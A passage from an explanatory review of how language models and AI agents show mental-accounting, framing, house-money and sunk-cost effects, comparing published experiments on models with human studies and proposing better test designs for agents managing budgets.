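
The jacket-and-calculator problem avoids this difficulty, because a discount on one item is little evidence of whether the other is worth buying. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023), in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, gave it to text-davinci-003, an OpenAI GPT-3.5 model. It was one of 14 experiments they took from Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated well-known psychology studies with human participants.

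The human results here are odds ratios, meaning the odds of making the drive when the cheap item is on sale divided by the odds when the expensive item is. A ratio of 1 means that the item makes no difference. Park and colleagues list 4.96 for the original experiment and 2.06 for Many Labs 2 (95% confidence interval 1.87 to 2.27). Li and Feldman's replication failed, but its 11% and 7% imply an odds ratio of about 1.6, in the same direction as Many Labs 2 and not much smaller.

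Park and colleagues could not calculate a ratio for the model because its answers showed almost no variation over about 1,000 runs. If the model chooses to make the drive in every run of both versions, the odds are infinite in both and their ratio has no meaning. They found the same lack of variation in five more of the 14 experiments and named it the "correct answer" effect.

Fungibility predicts these identical answers, because a shopper who values saving $5 equally on any item will make the drive for both or for neither. But the answers are weak evidence of fungibility, since a model that always recommends saving money would give them whether or not it used mental accounting.

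Varying the discount would help reveal inconsistencies that a fixed $5 discount can hide. Suppose a model makes the drive for a discount of at least $2 on the calculator but at least $4 on the jacket. It treats the same saving differently depending on the item, yet at $5 it drives in both cases and appears consistent. A researcher who raises the discount from $1 in small steps can find the two thresholds and compare them. They should match if the model treats money as fungible.

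Probabilities can also reveal a difference that doesn't show up in the answers. A model computes a score for each possible answer and converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose "yes" beats "no" by 10 points when the calculator is on sale and by 8 when the jacket is. At the default setting that Park and colleagues used, the chance of a "no" is then about 0.005% in the first case and 0.03% in the second. Running each version 500 times would most likely produce only "yes" answers, even though "no" is about seven times as likely when the jacket is on sale.

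Imperatrice and colleagues tested Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. They gave it a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble with the same expected value, described either as gains or as losses. Jev chose the certain outcome in all 500 responses about gains and in 485 of 500 about losses, but the average probability it gave the gamble was 34 percentage points higher for losses. Such a shift could change the behavior of an agent that acts only when a probability passes some threshold, even if the favored option stays the same.

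Getting the same answer from a model 1,000 times is not the same as getting it from 1,000 shoppers. In another of Park and colleagues' experiments, the model called itself a political conservative in 99.6% of runs, but when they reversed the order of the options, it called itself a liberal in 99.3%. Most of the uniform answers they retested stayed the same when they changed the order, but some did not, so researchers who use only one wording can mistake an effect of presentation for a firm preference.

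The jacket problem's fame is another reason for doubt. Textbooks and articles have included it for more than 40 years, usually with an explanation of why both versions deserve the same answer, and a model may have learned that explanation along with the problem. Jev's results show how much this could matter. Jev answered a classic probability question correctly in all 500 responses, but was wrong in all 500 on an adapted version that relied on the same rule. The framing result changed too. In an adapted scenario, Jev always chose the certain outcome, and describing the outcomes as losses now lowered the probability of the gamble by an average of 11 points. Any test of labels based on a published experiment therefore needs at least new items, prices and settings.

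### Old prices and present value

A mental account can also distort a choice by preserving an outdated price. Eldar Shafir, Peter Diamond and Amos Tversky studied this in their 1997 work on money illusion, the tendency to judge money by the number of dollars instead of what they can buy. In their mental-accounting problem, one bookstore buys a book for $20 and sells it for $44. A second store buys the same book a year later for $22, after 10% inflation, and sells it for $45. Most people thought the first seller had made the better deal.

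Subtracting the purchase price gives a profit of $24 a copy for the first store and $23 for the second. But $20 a year earlier had the same buying power as $22 at the time of the second purchase, so after adjusting for inflation the first store earned $22, a dollar less than the second. People seem to have used the original price without making this adjustment.

In *Money Illusion in Large Language Models*, Ciganovic, Macchitella and Panaccione (2025) put the 1997 questions to much newer models: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Grok 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They used 12 scenarios about earnings, transactions, contracts and mental accounting, mostly in the original wording. They ran them in the companies' free chatbots at the default settings, so the responses resemble what an ordinary user would see. As with the jacket problem, however, the questions may have been in the models'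 training data.

These items concern the value of money over time. They do not test whether a model would move a dollar from one labeled pot to another. The question about the booksellers is also a little ambiguous. "A better deal" could mean a larger profit after inflation or a larger margin on the price paid, and the first store had the larger margin, at 120% against about 105%. A researcher should therefore state the goal, for example by asking which seller can now buy more with the profit.

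Agents may face a version of this problem with prepaid credits. Suppose an agent has 100 search credits that its principal bought for 10 cents each, and the price has since risen to 15 cents. If the principal will have to replace each credit the agent uses, a search costs 15 cents, regardless of the original price. An agent that counts each search as 10 cents will search too much. If the credits expire tonight and nobody can sell them, a search costs nothing. To test this, a researcher could change the old purchase price while keeping the current price, the expiry date and the number of credits the same. The agent should search equally often in every version.

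### Windfalls and earned income

Labels can also show where money came from. People who keep accounts by source may spend a lottery prize more freely than the same amount in wages. Simulated economies in which language models play the residents seem well suited to testing whether models do the same, provided the experiment compares windfalls with equal amounts from another source.

Suppose a researcher simulates a town of 100 agents, gives 20 of them an unexpected $1,000 and finds that they spend 3 to 4% of it. If the researcher chose the 20 at random, the other 80 help show what the 20 would have spent anyway, so the comparison measures the effect of having another $1,000. It does not show how the agents would have treated $1,000 with a different label, and we cannot call 3 to 4% high or low without something to compare it with.

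An agent that treats all money alike could choose to spend such a small share. If savings earn 3% a year after inflation, an agent can spend $30 of the $1,000 each year without reducing the original sum. An agent that cares about the distant future might do that with any single payment, earned or unearned. An agent that ignores its bank balance and plans only from its monthly wage would also spend little, but for a different reason.

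The prize still needs to be compared with an equal sum of earned income, paid all at once. A one-time overtime bonus would be a closer match than a raise of $1,000 a month, which is worth far more than a single $1,000 payment because the agent can expect it again next month. If agents spend 3.5% of both the prize and the bonus, the source made no difference. The source is a plausible explanation if they spend 3.5% of the prize but 1% of the bonus, provided that both payments arrived on the same day and the overtime left the agents with as much free time to shop.

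A simpler way to hold all this constant is to change the record and leave out the history. An agent shopping with $1,000 could see one $1,000 entry marked "salary" in half the runs, and a $700 entry marked "salary" and a $300 entry marked "refund" in the rest. A personal assistant might see the second record after its user received a $300 refund on a television. The balance and the shopping list are the same in both records, so a consistent difference in purchases would have to come from the labels or from splitting the sum. Researchers could separate these two causes by adding a third record, with $700 and $300 entries both marked "salary".

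The 20 recipients in a town are not 20 independent observations, because one agent's spending is another's income and agents that talk to each other can copy each other's plans. A researcher would need to run the whole town many times, with different recipients each time, and compare the runs.

### The name of an asset and the name of a pot

Names may affect how a model invests as well as how it spends. A researcher can measure this by swapping the names of two assets without changing their financial attributes. Suppose one fund returns 4% a year on average with a standard deviation of 5%, and another returns 8% with a standard deviation of 15%. In half the runs the first is called "Harbor Income" and the second "Summit Growth", and in the other half the names are reversed. If a model picks the 4% fund in 80% of runs when it is called "Harbor Income" and 60% when it is called "Summit Growth",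 the names change how often it picks that fund by 20 percentage points. A model whose choices depended only on the numbers would pick it equally often under both names.

Real names make the result harder to interpret because they carry information. A model that sees a "US Treasury fund" with a standard deviation of 15% may reasonably suspect a mistake in the figures and give some weight to the name. Invented names reduce this problem, though even "income" and "growth" suggest something about the investment. The researcher also has to vary the order of the funds, because Buchanan and Foster found that several models strongly prefer a particular option letter.

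For a budget, the relevant kind of mental accounting is treating money differently because of its label. A fund's name labels what the model buys, so even an unconfounded effect of that name would not be mental accounting in this sense. To test the effect of the money's label, the researcher would keep both funds and their names fixed and describe the $1,000 to invest as either "salary" or "bonus". Thaler's house-money effect suggests that people would choose the riskier fund more often with the bonus. "Retirement savings" would be a poor label because it implies a date when the owner needs the money, which is a good reason to invest differently.

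## How models group gains and losses and when they close an account

Labels affect which account a sum of money goes into. Thaler's theory also covers whether people count two outcomes together or separately, and when they settle an account and start again from zero. The same issues arise for an agent, because its spending record can list every saving and overrun or show only a running total.

### Two gains apart, two losses together

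The shape of the value function implies that people should prefer to count gains separately and combine losses if they group outcomes to feel as good as possible, which is called hedonic framing. With the 1992 estimates (exponents of 0.88 and a loss factor λ of 2.25), gains of $50 and $25 are worth 31.3 and 17.0 when counted separately, or 48.3 in total. A single gain of $75 is worth only 44.7 because each additional dollar adds less value. Losses of $50 and $25 total −108.6 when counted separately and −100.5 when combined.

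This doesn't depend on the exact estimates. On any curve that starts at zero and flattens, part of a gain is worth at least its proportional share of the whole:

v(x) ≥ [x / (x + y)] v(x + y) and v(y) ≥ [y / (x + y)] v(x + y)

Adding the two gives v(x) + v(y) ≥ v(x + y). For losses the signs reverse.

Thaler added two rules for mixed outcomes. People should cancel a loss against a larger gain, but keep a small gain separate from a large loss, as a "silver lining". He tested all four rules on 87 statistics students at Cornell by describing two men whose gains and losses added up to the same total and asking which man was happier, or more upset.

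| Rule | Mr. A | Mr. B | Value for A, counted apart | Value for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate gains | Wins $50 and $25 in two lotteries | Wins $75 in one lottery | 48.3 | 44.7 |
| Combine losses | Owes $100 in federal tax and $50 in state tax | Owes $150 in federal tax | −199.8 | −185.0 |
| Cancel a loss against a larger gain | Wins $100 and pays $80 for a damaged rug | Wins $20 | −48.8 | 14.0 |
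| Keep a silver lining | Pays $200 for car repairs and wins $25 | Pays $175 for car repairs | −221.3 | −211.9 |

In the lottery question, 56 students thought Mr. A was happier, 16 chose Mr. B and 15 saw no difference, according to a summary by the accounting professor James R. Martin. Large majorities also answered the other three questions as Thaler predicted.

On the last question, most students thought Mr. A was better off, but the formula with the 1992 estimates gives Mr. B the higher value. Counting the $25 separately adds 17.0 to the total value, while subtracting it from the repair bill adds 26.4, because λ also multiplies the reduction in the loss. With a $200 loss, counting a gain separately gives the higher value only if the gain is below about 67 cents. A model that combined the two amounts would therefore differ from the students but agree with the standard formula.

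Researchers still use these questions. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked them of 2,058 Americans while collecting data for "digital twins", language models that simulate particular people from their survey answers. They scored each person by the share of choices that matched Thaler's predictions, and they list each question with two options. A model that rates the two outcomes equally would still have to pick one. If it picked at random, it would average 50%, which could look like weak mental accounting. A "no difference" option, which Thaler's students had, avoids this problem.

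### Prompts in four languages

In 2024, Leng tested several of these ideas on language models with prompts in English, Chinese, Spanish and French. The results are now mainly of historical interest, but few other studies cover so many parts of the theory. The Spanish and French prompts produced human-like value curves, but the models did not combine or separate outcomes the way people do to increase pleasure and reduce pain. Leng suggests that the models' greater sensitivity to losses and weaker sensitivity to gains may explain this.

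In the standard formula, a steeper curve for losses can explain a model's answers only for mixed outcomes, because the loss factor λ multiplies both sides of a comparison between two losses and does not appear in a comparison between two gains. To change the answer in either of those cases, the model's curve would also have to bend differently.

Leng also examined payment decoupling, which means separating the time of payment from the time of use and can make a price feel less painful. Prelec and Loewenstein (1998), in *The Red and the Black*, proposed that people feel better about paying in advance because they can think of the enjoyment to come. Their model predicts that people will prefer a flat monthly fee for unlimited internet access to paying for what they use, even if the flat fee costs more.

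In all four languages, the models distinguished between purchases used immediately and those used later, as people do. Leng treats this as evidence of transaction utility, Thaler's term for the pleasure or annoyance of paying less or more than a price that seems fair. It could also reflect impatience, since a buyer who values the present more will pay less for something that arrives next month. To isolate decoupling, a researcher would have to change the date of payment but not the date of use, and adjust the price for interest.

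The last set of tests concerned outcomes spread over time. In Chinese, Spanish and French, but not English, the models tended to separate losses as well as gains. Leng says people typically separate only gains, but Thaler and Eric Johnson found in 1990 that people also preferred to have two losses on different days, apparently because one loss makes the next more painful. The non-English results may therefore be closer to human behavior than Leng's comparison implies.

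Leng varied the personality, cognitive skills and social background that the prompts assigned to the models and traced how these changes affected their reasoning and answers. In some respects, the models' reasoning appeared more rational than people's. The choice of language alone changed several results, so a test in English cannot establish how an agent will behave for a user who writes in Spanish.

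### Open and closed accounts

Thaler and Johnson introduced the house-money effect in their 1990 paper. The usual explanation is that gamblers keep their winnings in the same mental account as the next bet, so a loss only reduces their gain. Once they treat the winnings as their own money, they feel the full loss.

Some studies had found that people take more risk after a loss, and others that they take less. Imas (2016), in *The Realization Effect*, reconciled these results by distinguishing paper losses, which are still open, from realized losses, which have been settled. People took more risk after a paper loss and less after a realized one. Imas defines an outcome as realized when money, or something else that holds value, moves from one account to another.

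In his main experiment, people made four bets on a die. One of the six numbers paid seven times the stake, and the other five lost it. After the third bet, the experimenter either settled the earnings so far or left them unsettled, and then compared how much people staked on the fourth bet in each case.

The value function shows why settling an account could matter. A €0.50 bet has a one-in-six chance of netting €3. The table applies the 1992 estimates to this bet for someone who is €3 ahead, €3 behind or starting from a closed account.

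| Account before the last bet | Value without the bet | Value with the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Open, €3 ahead | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Open, €3 behind | −5.92 | −5.65 |
| Closed | 0 | −0.58 |

The bet is attractive in both open accounts and unattractive in the closed one. For the person who is behind, it appeals mostly as a chance to get back to zero. Someone who valued money in proportion to its amount and gave losses no extra weight would gain about 8 cents from the bet in all three cases, and so would always take it.

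Merkle, Müller-Dethard and Weber (2020), in *Closing a mental account*, repeated the experiment with 203 people. After losses, people with open accounts staked an average of 16 cents more than those with closed accounts, which was not a statistically significant difference. The original experiment had found a difference of 38 cents. After gains, people with open accounts staked 22 cents more, which was significant. People who were ahead on paper almost never staked more than they had won, which fits the house-money explanation.

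Merkle and colleagues then tested another 304 people on bets with symmetric outcomes and bets with frequent small gains and rare large losses. Neither type of bet produced a significant effect. Their theory predicts this, because a small gain cannot bring a losing account back to zero and a large loss can exceed the earlier winnings. A test on language models should therefore use long shots, as Imas did, because a null result with an even bet would match the human result.

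### Looking for the realization effect inside a model

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, tested the effect on 25 language models and then examined the internal calculations of one of them. Their prompts covered 11 combinations of paper and realized gains and losses. Each prompt asked for a wager from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a preferred level of slot-machine risk from 1 to 5. They collected 53,547 usable wagers.

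The earlier outcome affected the models' answers differently from people's. Large paper losses raised wagers, as expected, but small paper losses lowered them. Paper gains also lowered wagers, although the house-money effect predicts an increase. The models wagered more after larger realized losses than after small ones, whereas people become more cautious after a realized loss.

Two features of the analysis limit these conclusions. Walsh and Barkett compared paper outcomes with breaking even on paper, and realized outcomes with a small realized loss. These comparisons only indirectly test the human effect, which is the difference in people's behavior after a paper loss and after a realized loss of the same size. Walsh and Barkett also pooled the 25 models, which can hide opposite tendencies among them.

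The internal tests used Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model with public weights. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Walsh and Barkett wrote 756 pairs of prompts that differed in whether an outcome was open or closed, including stories about budgets, reimbursements and casinos. At layer 18, they subtracted the average activations for open outcomes from those for closed ones. The difference gave them a direction, and they could measure how far along it any new prompt's activations fell.

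The closed version scored higher on the direction in 91% of 756 new pairs of prompts, and in 81% of the 324 pairs that asked for a wager or an investment. So Gemma's activations contained information about whether an account was open.

That information did not appear to affect the wagers. Wagers were 84 francs larger for each standard deviation increase in a prompt's score along the direction, but the difference fell to 5 francs after Walsh and Barkett controlled for features such as the topic and the amount at stake. Within matched pairs, the correlation between the change in score and the change in wager was only 0.07.

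They also added the direction to the activations while Gemma wrote its answer. If Gemma used this information to choose a wager, pushing toward "closed" and pushing toward "open" should have had opposite effects on the wager. Instead, a push of 50 units toward "closed" raised the average wager by 7 francs, and an equal push toward "open" raised it by 12. The median change was zero in both cases.

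The intervention was fairly crude because it changed only one layer at a single position in the text. With the push toward "open", 222 of 648 answers did not contain exactly the two numbers requested. When asked directly whether an outcome was paper or realized, Gemma was right only about 52% of the time, though some of those prompts repeated the instructions by mistake. A model that can barely answer that question is unlikely to base its wagers on the answer, but a larger model might behave differently.

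When deciding which mental accounts to close, investors often sell shares that have risen and keep those that have fallen, a habit known as the disposition effect. Yee and Sharma, in *Calibrating Behavioral Parameters with Large Language Models*, report disposition ratios of 0.01 to 0.21 for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 1.6 for people. They interpret the lower ratios as less bias.

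But the usual disposition ratio divides the rate of selling winners by the rate of selling losers, so a neutral investor scores 1. If Yee and Sharma used that ratio, the models sold losers more than four times as readily as winners, which is a strong reversal of the disposition effect. Selling losers may be sensible if the scenarios gave a reason to expect falling shares to keep falling, but a model that does so this much more readily isn't indifferent to past gains and losses.

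*Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (Dubedy, 2026) had GPT-4.1 play a slot machine round by round. The model played an average of 37 rounds when it had $50 and the role of a poor person, but only one when it had $10,000 and the role of a rich person. Dubedy explains this difference with prospect theory, but the instructions explain it at least as well, because they told the rich character to "avoid unnecessary risk" and the poor one to "take calculated risks". The experiment also did not compare open accounts with settled ones.

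### Outcomes rated alone and side by side

Grouping also affects how models rate outcomes. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked ten models to rate how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12, from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). The ratings are written answers and are not evidence that the models feel anything.

When each outcome had its own prompt, the nine models trained to follow instructions gave strong ratings even to small amounts, and their ratings levelled off as the amounts grew. The exponents of their rating curves ranged from 0.01 to 0.37, far below the 0.88 estimated from people's choices. Most models also rated gains more intensely than equal losses, whereas people rate the two about equally in this task. Gemini 3 Flash gave gains of £6 to £12 nearly the maximum rating, but rated losses of the same size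 only about halfway down the scale. The tenth model, a version of Llama 3.1 not trained to follow instructions, showed the same pattern in earlier data.

Marks and Vollberg then let two of the models, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, compare outcomes. When the models could see their own earlier ratings, the exponents rose from 0.16–0.20 to 0.34–0.56. When they rated all the outcomes in one list, the exponents rose to 0.87–0.98, which is nearly linear. The extra weight on gains disappeared for GPT-5 nano and became a small extra weight on losses for Kimi K2.5. A version about share prices gave similar results, except that the asymmetry disappeared for both models.

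A list may lead a model to spread its answers evenly, whatever it is rating. The condition with earlier ratings in view is a better control because the model still answered one question at a time. The curve straightened in that condition too, but less.

These exponents affect how much hedonic framing could matter. Splitting a gain into two equal parts multiplies its total value by 2^(1−ρ), where ρ is the exponent. The increase is 9% at the human estimate of 0.88, 74% at 0.2, and 1% at 0.98. A model that rated two gains in separate prompts would therefore appear to favor splitting them far more than people do, but the same model would show almost no preference if it rated them in one list.

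The ratings did not reliably explain the models' choices. In a separate task, the models chose between a sure amount and a gamble. Five of them, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it paid more on average. Estimates of λ ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, showing little of the loss aversion found in people and no sign of the extra weight on gains. Formulas based on a model's own ratings generally predicted its choices no better than formulas based on the amounts of money. This agrees with what happened to the ratings when outcomes appeared in a list, since a choice also presents outcomes side by side.

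### Reviewing a balance after every task or once a month

None of these experiments gave an agent a monthly budget, so the predictions that follow are inferences.

How often an agent reviews its balance can change which risks it takes. Suppose it can buy research reports, each with an even chance of saving its principal $20 or wasting $10. The average gain is $5 per report. An agent that counts losses at 2.25 times their size and reviews its balance after every purchase values a report at 10 − 11.25, or −1.25, and declines it. If it reviews 20 purchases together, it sees a loss only when six or fewer succeed, which has a 5.8% probability. It then values the 20 reports at about 97.5 and buys them all.

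This difference appears only if λ is above 2. Marks and Vollberg's highest estimate was 1.59 and Yee and Sharma's was 1.90, so agents built on those models should buy the reports on either schedule. Yee and Sharma also found that describing a loss-averse character in the prompt moved models toward human behavior, so an agent with such a prompt might start to decline the reports. An agent also has to recognize that a choice will recur to benefit from a monthly review. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models capable of distinguishing between single and repeated gambles*, report that models can make that distinction.

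The schedule may matter more if the agent scores its own results. With an exponent of 0.18, in the range for outcomes rated alone, a saving of £10 scores only 1.8 times as high as a saving of 40 pence. With an exponent of 0.96, Kimi K2.5's figure for gains rated in a list, the £10 saving scores 22 times as high. An agent that rated each task as it finished and added up the scores could therefore prefer two savings of 40 pence to one of £10, but it would not if it rated the month's results in one list.

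Leng's results suggest that prompts in Chinese, Spanish or French might lead an agent to count each overrun as a separate loss after every task, even if a saving would offset it in a monthly statement. Payment decoupling predicts that agents will use paid tools more freely when they are billed at the end of the month, even though each call costs the same.

If agents followed the human realization effect, an agent that closed its account after each task would become more cautious after an overrun, while one that kept the account open all month would favor long shots when it was behind. Walsh and Barkett's results give little reason to expect this pattern. A researcher could test for it by giving an agent $80 and the same remaining tasks with one of two records. In the first, the account is still open, began at $100 and is $20 over plan. In the second, the principal has written off the overrun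 and opened a new account with $80. An agent that considers only what it can still spend would take the same risks in both cases.

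## Sunk costs: whether past spending changes the next decision

An agent that has overspent on a task cannot get the money back, so the overrun is a sunk cost. Its next decision should depend only on what each option will cost and return from now on. But Arkes and Blumer (1985) found in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* that people are more likely to continue with something once they have put money, effort or time into it. One explanation, from mental accounting, is that a payment opens an account for the project, and people carry on to avoid closing that account at a loss.

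Arkes and Blumer illustrate the sunk cost effect with an example from Thaler. Suppose a football fan has a ticket to a game during a blizzard. Enduring the storm would feel as bad as losing $20, and the game would be just enjoyable enough to make up for it, so with a free ticket he has no preference between going and staying home. If he paid $12 for the ticket, the 1992 estimates of the value function put staying home at −20.0. Going combines the $12 and the storm into a loss of $32, worth −47.5, and the game adds 31.4, for a total of −16.1. He goes because the loss curve flattens as losses grow, so the storm feels less bad on top of the $12 loss than it would alone. If he had already written off the $12, he would again have no preference.

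### The airplane and the theater tickets

Arkes and Blumer's best-known question concerns an airline president who has put $10 million into a plane that radar can't detect. With the project 90% complete, another firm starts selling a similar plane that is faster and far more economical. Of 48 students, 41 (85%) said they would spend the last 10% of the research funds to finish. Another 60 students read a version in which the company had not yet started and an employee suggested spending its last $1 million of research funds on such a plane. Only 10 (17%) agreed.

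The versions differ in more than past spending, since a plane that costs $1 million in total may be worse than one that costs $10 million. Arkes and Blumer therefore raised the price of the new plane to $10 million for a third group, and again 10 of 60 agreed. But that president still has to spend $10 million, rather than $1 million. Both differences make the new plane less attractive, so the 69-point gap may overstate the effect of past spending.

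Arkes and Blumer avoided this problem in a field experiment that randomly charged buyers of theater season tickets either the normal $15 or a price discounted by $2 or $7. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used an average of 4.11 tickets, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups. The sample was only 54 people, and the differences were barely significant on a one-sided test. They disappeared over the last five plays. *A Model of Mental Accounting and Reference Price Adaptation* offers a reason for such fading by treating a purchase as an item in a mental account, with a book value that adapts over time.

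In another question, people held nonrefundable tickets for two ski trips on the same weekend, and 54% chose a $100 trip over a $50 trip they expected to enjoy more. Knowing about sunk costs made little difference. In a later round, about a third of students taking an economics course that had covered sunk costs still chose the $100 trip, about the same share as among students who had never studied economics.

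Arkes and Blumer attribute the sunk cost effect to people not wanting to appear wasteful. When 89 people had to throw away one of two identical dinners, 21 kept the one that had cost $5 and two kept the one that had cost $3. *Revisiting the psychology of waste* repeated three later studies by Arkes, using 659 people, and supported two of them, with smaller effects than the originals.

### Three tests on language models

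The null result for gpt-oss-120B comes from *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, which gave the model business stories with or without a sentence about earlier investment and measured the difference in how often it chose to continue. The prompts covered 12 combinations of three factors: whether they named the psychological experiment or presented a routine task, whether they used the textbook story or an invented project, and whether they gave the model an agreeable persona, a skeptical one, or none.

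The difference was exactly zero in nine of the 12. In the other three, all with the skeptical persona, it was +0.6, −1.3 and −1.9 points, or one to three answers out of 160. The study compares this with a human effect of about 35 points, a summary figure it bases on Arkes and Blumer and a 2012 meta-analysis. However, its stories also stated that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project was more cost-effective. A model that follows that statement will abandon the project whether or not it is sensitive to past spending.

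Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested agents that had to find an answer themselves. They wrote small collections of documents about fictional people and organizations so that models could not rely on memory. One question was which organization the curator of the "Norwick Trials" founded. Four documents lead from the event to the curator and then to the organization. Another chain leads through the organizing committee to the wrong organization.

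Each agent started with one of three histories: no earlier work, ten search steps along the dead end, or ten steps through neutral documents. The neutral history had the same structure and nearly the same length as the dead-end one, which controlled for the effect of having more text to read. The agent then had 12 tool calls to search, open documents and answer.

Xiao and Yu recorded the agent's queries, the documents each search returned, the documents the agent opened and its final answer. They measured sunk cost from the returned documents, and counted an agent as having switched strategy if at least one search returned mostly documents from the productive chain. The sunk-cost effect is the percentage of runs with a switch after the neutral history minus the percentage after the dead-end history.

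Eight of the nine models switched less after the dead end. Claude Opus 5's switching rate fell 15.0 points, from 100% after the neutral history to 85% after the dead end. Six other models' rates fell by between 3.6 points (GPT-5.6 Luna) and 17.4 points (GLM-5). Qwen3-Next's fell 63.5 points, from 87% to 23.5%, and MiniMax M2.5 showed no effect. These figures describe the direction of the search and do not measure how many more answers were wrong.

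Both histories used ten steps, but they differed in whether the agent had spent those steps on its current path, much as the ticket problem compares losing a ticket with losing a bill of the same value. The dead-end documents also suggested a plausible organization, while the neutral ones mentioned no candidate. An agent that mistook that organization for the answer would have had no reason to switch, even if it ignored the steps it had already used. To isolate the effect of past spending, a researcher could give every agent the same dead-end documents and vary only how many searches it took to find them.

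The third test used Jev, the model that returns a probability for each option. Imperatrice and colleagues gave it the airplane problem and a rewritten version, each with and without the earlier investment. Jev chose not to invest in all 2,000 answers, but the average probability it gave to investing was higher when there was an earlier investment. It rose from 1.0% to 5.9% or 7.1% in the original problem, depending on the order of the options, and from zero to 9.2% or 9.4% in the rewritten version.

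| | *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* | Xiao and Yu | Imperatrice and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | gpt-oss-120B | Nine, including Claude Opus 5 | Jev |
| Task | Written business decision | Search through documents | Written business decision |
| Past expense | Money in a story | Ten search steps | Money in a story |
| Measure | Share of answers to continue | Share of runs with a change of strategy | Chosen answer and its probability |
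| Effect | None in 9 of 12 conditions, at most 1.9 points in the rest | 3.6 to 63.5 points in eight models, none in one | None on answers, 4.9 to 9.4 points on probability |

### Why the results differ

The written answers from gpt-oss-120B probably did not hide a shift as large as Jev's, because nine differences were exactly zero. Jev always selects the likelier option, so a 7% probability of investing never appears in its choices. The answers from gpt-oss-120B were random draws, so a 7% chance of continuing would have produced about 11 such answers out of 160, or perhaps four at the study's sampling setting, which favors likely answers. A much smaller shift could have gone unnoticed.

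Jev's probabilities can still matter in software. *Good Judgment, Bad Advice* (2026) used Jev to classify the state of an agent working at the command line as "continue", "investigate", "recover" or "abandon". If the probabilities of "continue" and "abandon" were a few percentage points apart, a shift like the one in the airplane problem could determine whether the agent kept going.

Familiarity with the problem explains little of the difference. Jev's shift was larger in the rewritten version, so Jev was not just repeating the published human result, though it may have learned that the famous version has a correct answer. Neither rewriting the story nor naming the experiment affected gpt-oss-120B's result, although naming the experiment in a conformity test raised that model's agreement with a wrong majority from zero to 83%.

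The choice of model matters, as it did in Chen and Jiao's experiments. Within Xiao and Yu's single setup, effects ranged from zero to 63.5 points across models. More capable models were not less affected. Opus 5 had a larger drop than Claude Haiku 4.5 (15.0 points against 6.7), and GPT-5.6 Sol had a slightly larger drop than the cheaper Luna (5.0 against 3.6). The three studies have no model in common, so they don't show whether gpt-oss-120B would also get stuck in a search, or whether Opus 5 would ignore past spending in a story.

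The comparison between written stories and agent tasks also lacks that overlap. Other studies give this explanation some support. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025), OpenAI's o4-mini invested $10 million in one of two company divisions, read five years of results, and then divided another $20 million between the divisions. The model gave its first choice an average of $4.65 million when that division had done badly and $14.41 million when it had done well. People in the 1976 study behind this test gave more to their first choice when it had done badly. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) found that a language model could match people's tendency to stick with their goals in a task with repeated choices, although the model may have trained on the published human data.

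A story in the prompt can also lead a model to keep funding a failing project. When Barkett and colleagues told o4-mini that it was an executive who had championed a failing division for over 20 years, it gave that division 69% of a $50 million budget. The prompt also tied the executive's stock options to the division and mentioned a divorce and a child's tuition, so the character had reasons besides past spending to support it. Barkett and colleagues report an even stronger effect when two models decided as equals. These pairs backed the failing division in 99.2% of runs, against 46.2% when one model decided and the other advised. Those percentages need checking, because the average shares listed for one division in the two groups, 0.462 and 0.992, cannot produce the reported overall average of 0.487.

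The kind of resource spent is an unlikely explanation. According to *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money* (2023), Soman found in 2001 that past spending affects people less when they spend time than when they spend money. If models followed that pattern, search steps should have had less influence than the millions of dollars in the stories.

The best explanation is how plainly the prompt describes the future. The stories given to gpt-oss-120B stated that stopping was better, and Jev read that a rival already sold a superior plane. Xiao and Yu's search agents had to discover for themselves that their path was a dead end. A researcher could test this explanation by telling the search agents about the dead end and removing the equivalent statement from the stories, using the same models for both. If the sunk-cost effect then disappeared from the search task and appeared in the stories,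 the information would matter more than the format.

People are also more likely to persist with their own projects. When Arkes and Blumer described the airline in the third person, 64% would finish the plane, compared with 85% when the reader was its president. Xiao and Yu found no such difference between describing the same earlier searches as the agent's own and describing them as another assistant's. For several models, though, the confidence interval was the same as in comparisons where every run had a switch, so ownership may have had no room to affect the result. Malberg and colleagues' test of escalation also varied who made the earlier decision, so GPT-4o's low score of 0.12 is evidence about the effect of ownership, not the effect of the amount spent.

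### When persistence is reasonable

Continuing after a large expense is not always a mistake. Suppose finishing a task has a probability *p* of producing something worth *V* and will cost another *c*. Stopping frees the agent for its best alternative, worth *A*, and may let it sell or reuse the unfinished work for *R*. If continuing would use up that work, the agent should continue only when:

pV − c > A + R

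The amount already spent does not appear in this formula, but what it bought can change *p*, *c* or *R*. Suppose an agent has spent $8 on cleaning a dataset, which lowered the cost of finishing from $10 to $2, and finishing has a 60% chance of producing a result worth $10. The expected value of continuing is $4 (0.6 × $10 − $2). Switching to another method that costs $6 and has a 90% chance of success is worth $3 (0.9 × $10 − $6). The agent should continue, even though the first method would have been a bad choice at the start, when it cost $10 for an expected return of $6.

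If finishing costs $4 instead, continuing is worth only $2 and the agent should switch. It should also switch in the original case if it can sell the half-cleaned data for $1.50 now, because the sale raises the value of stopping to $4.50.

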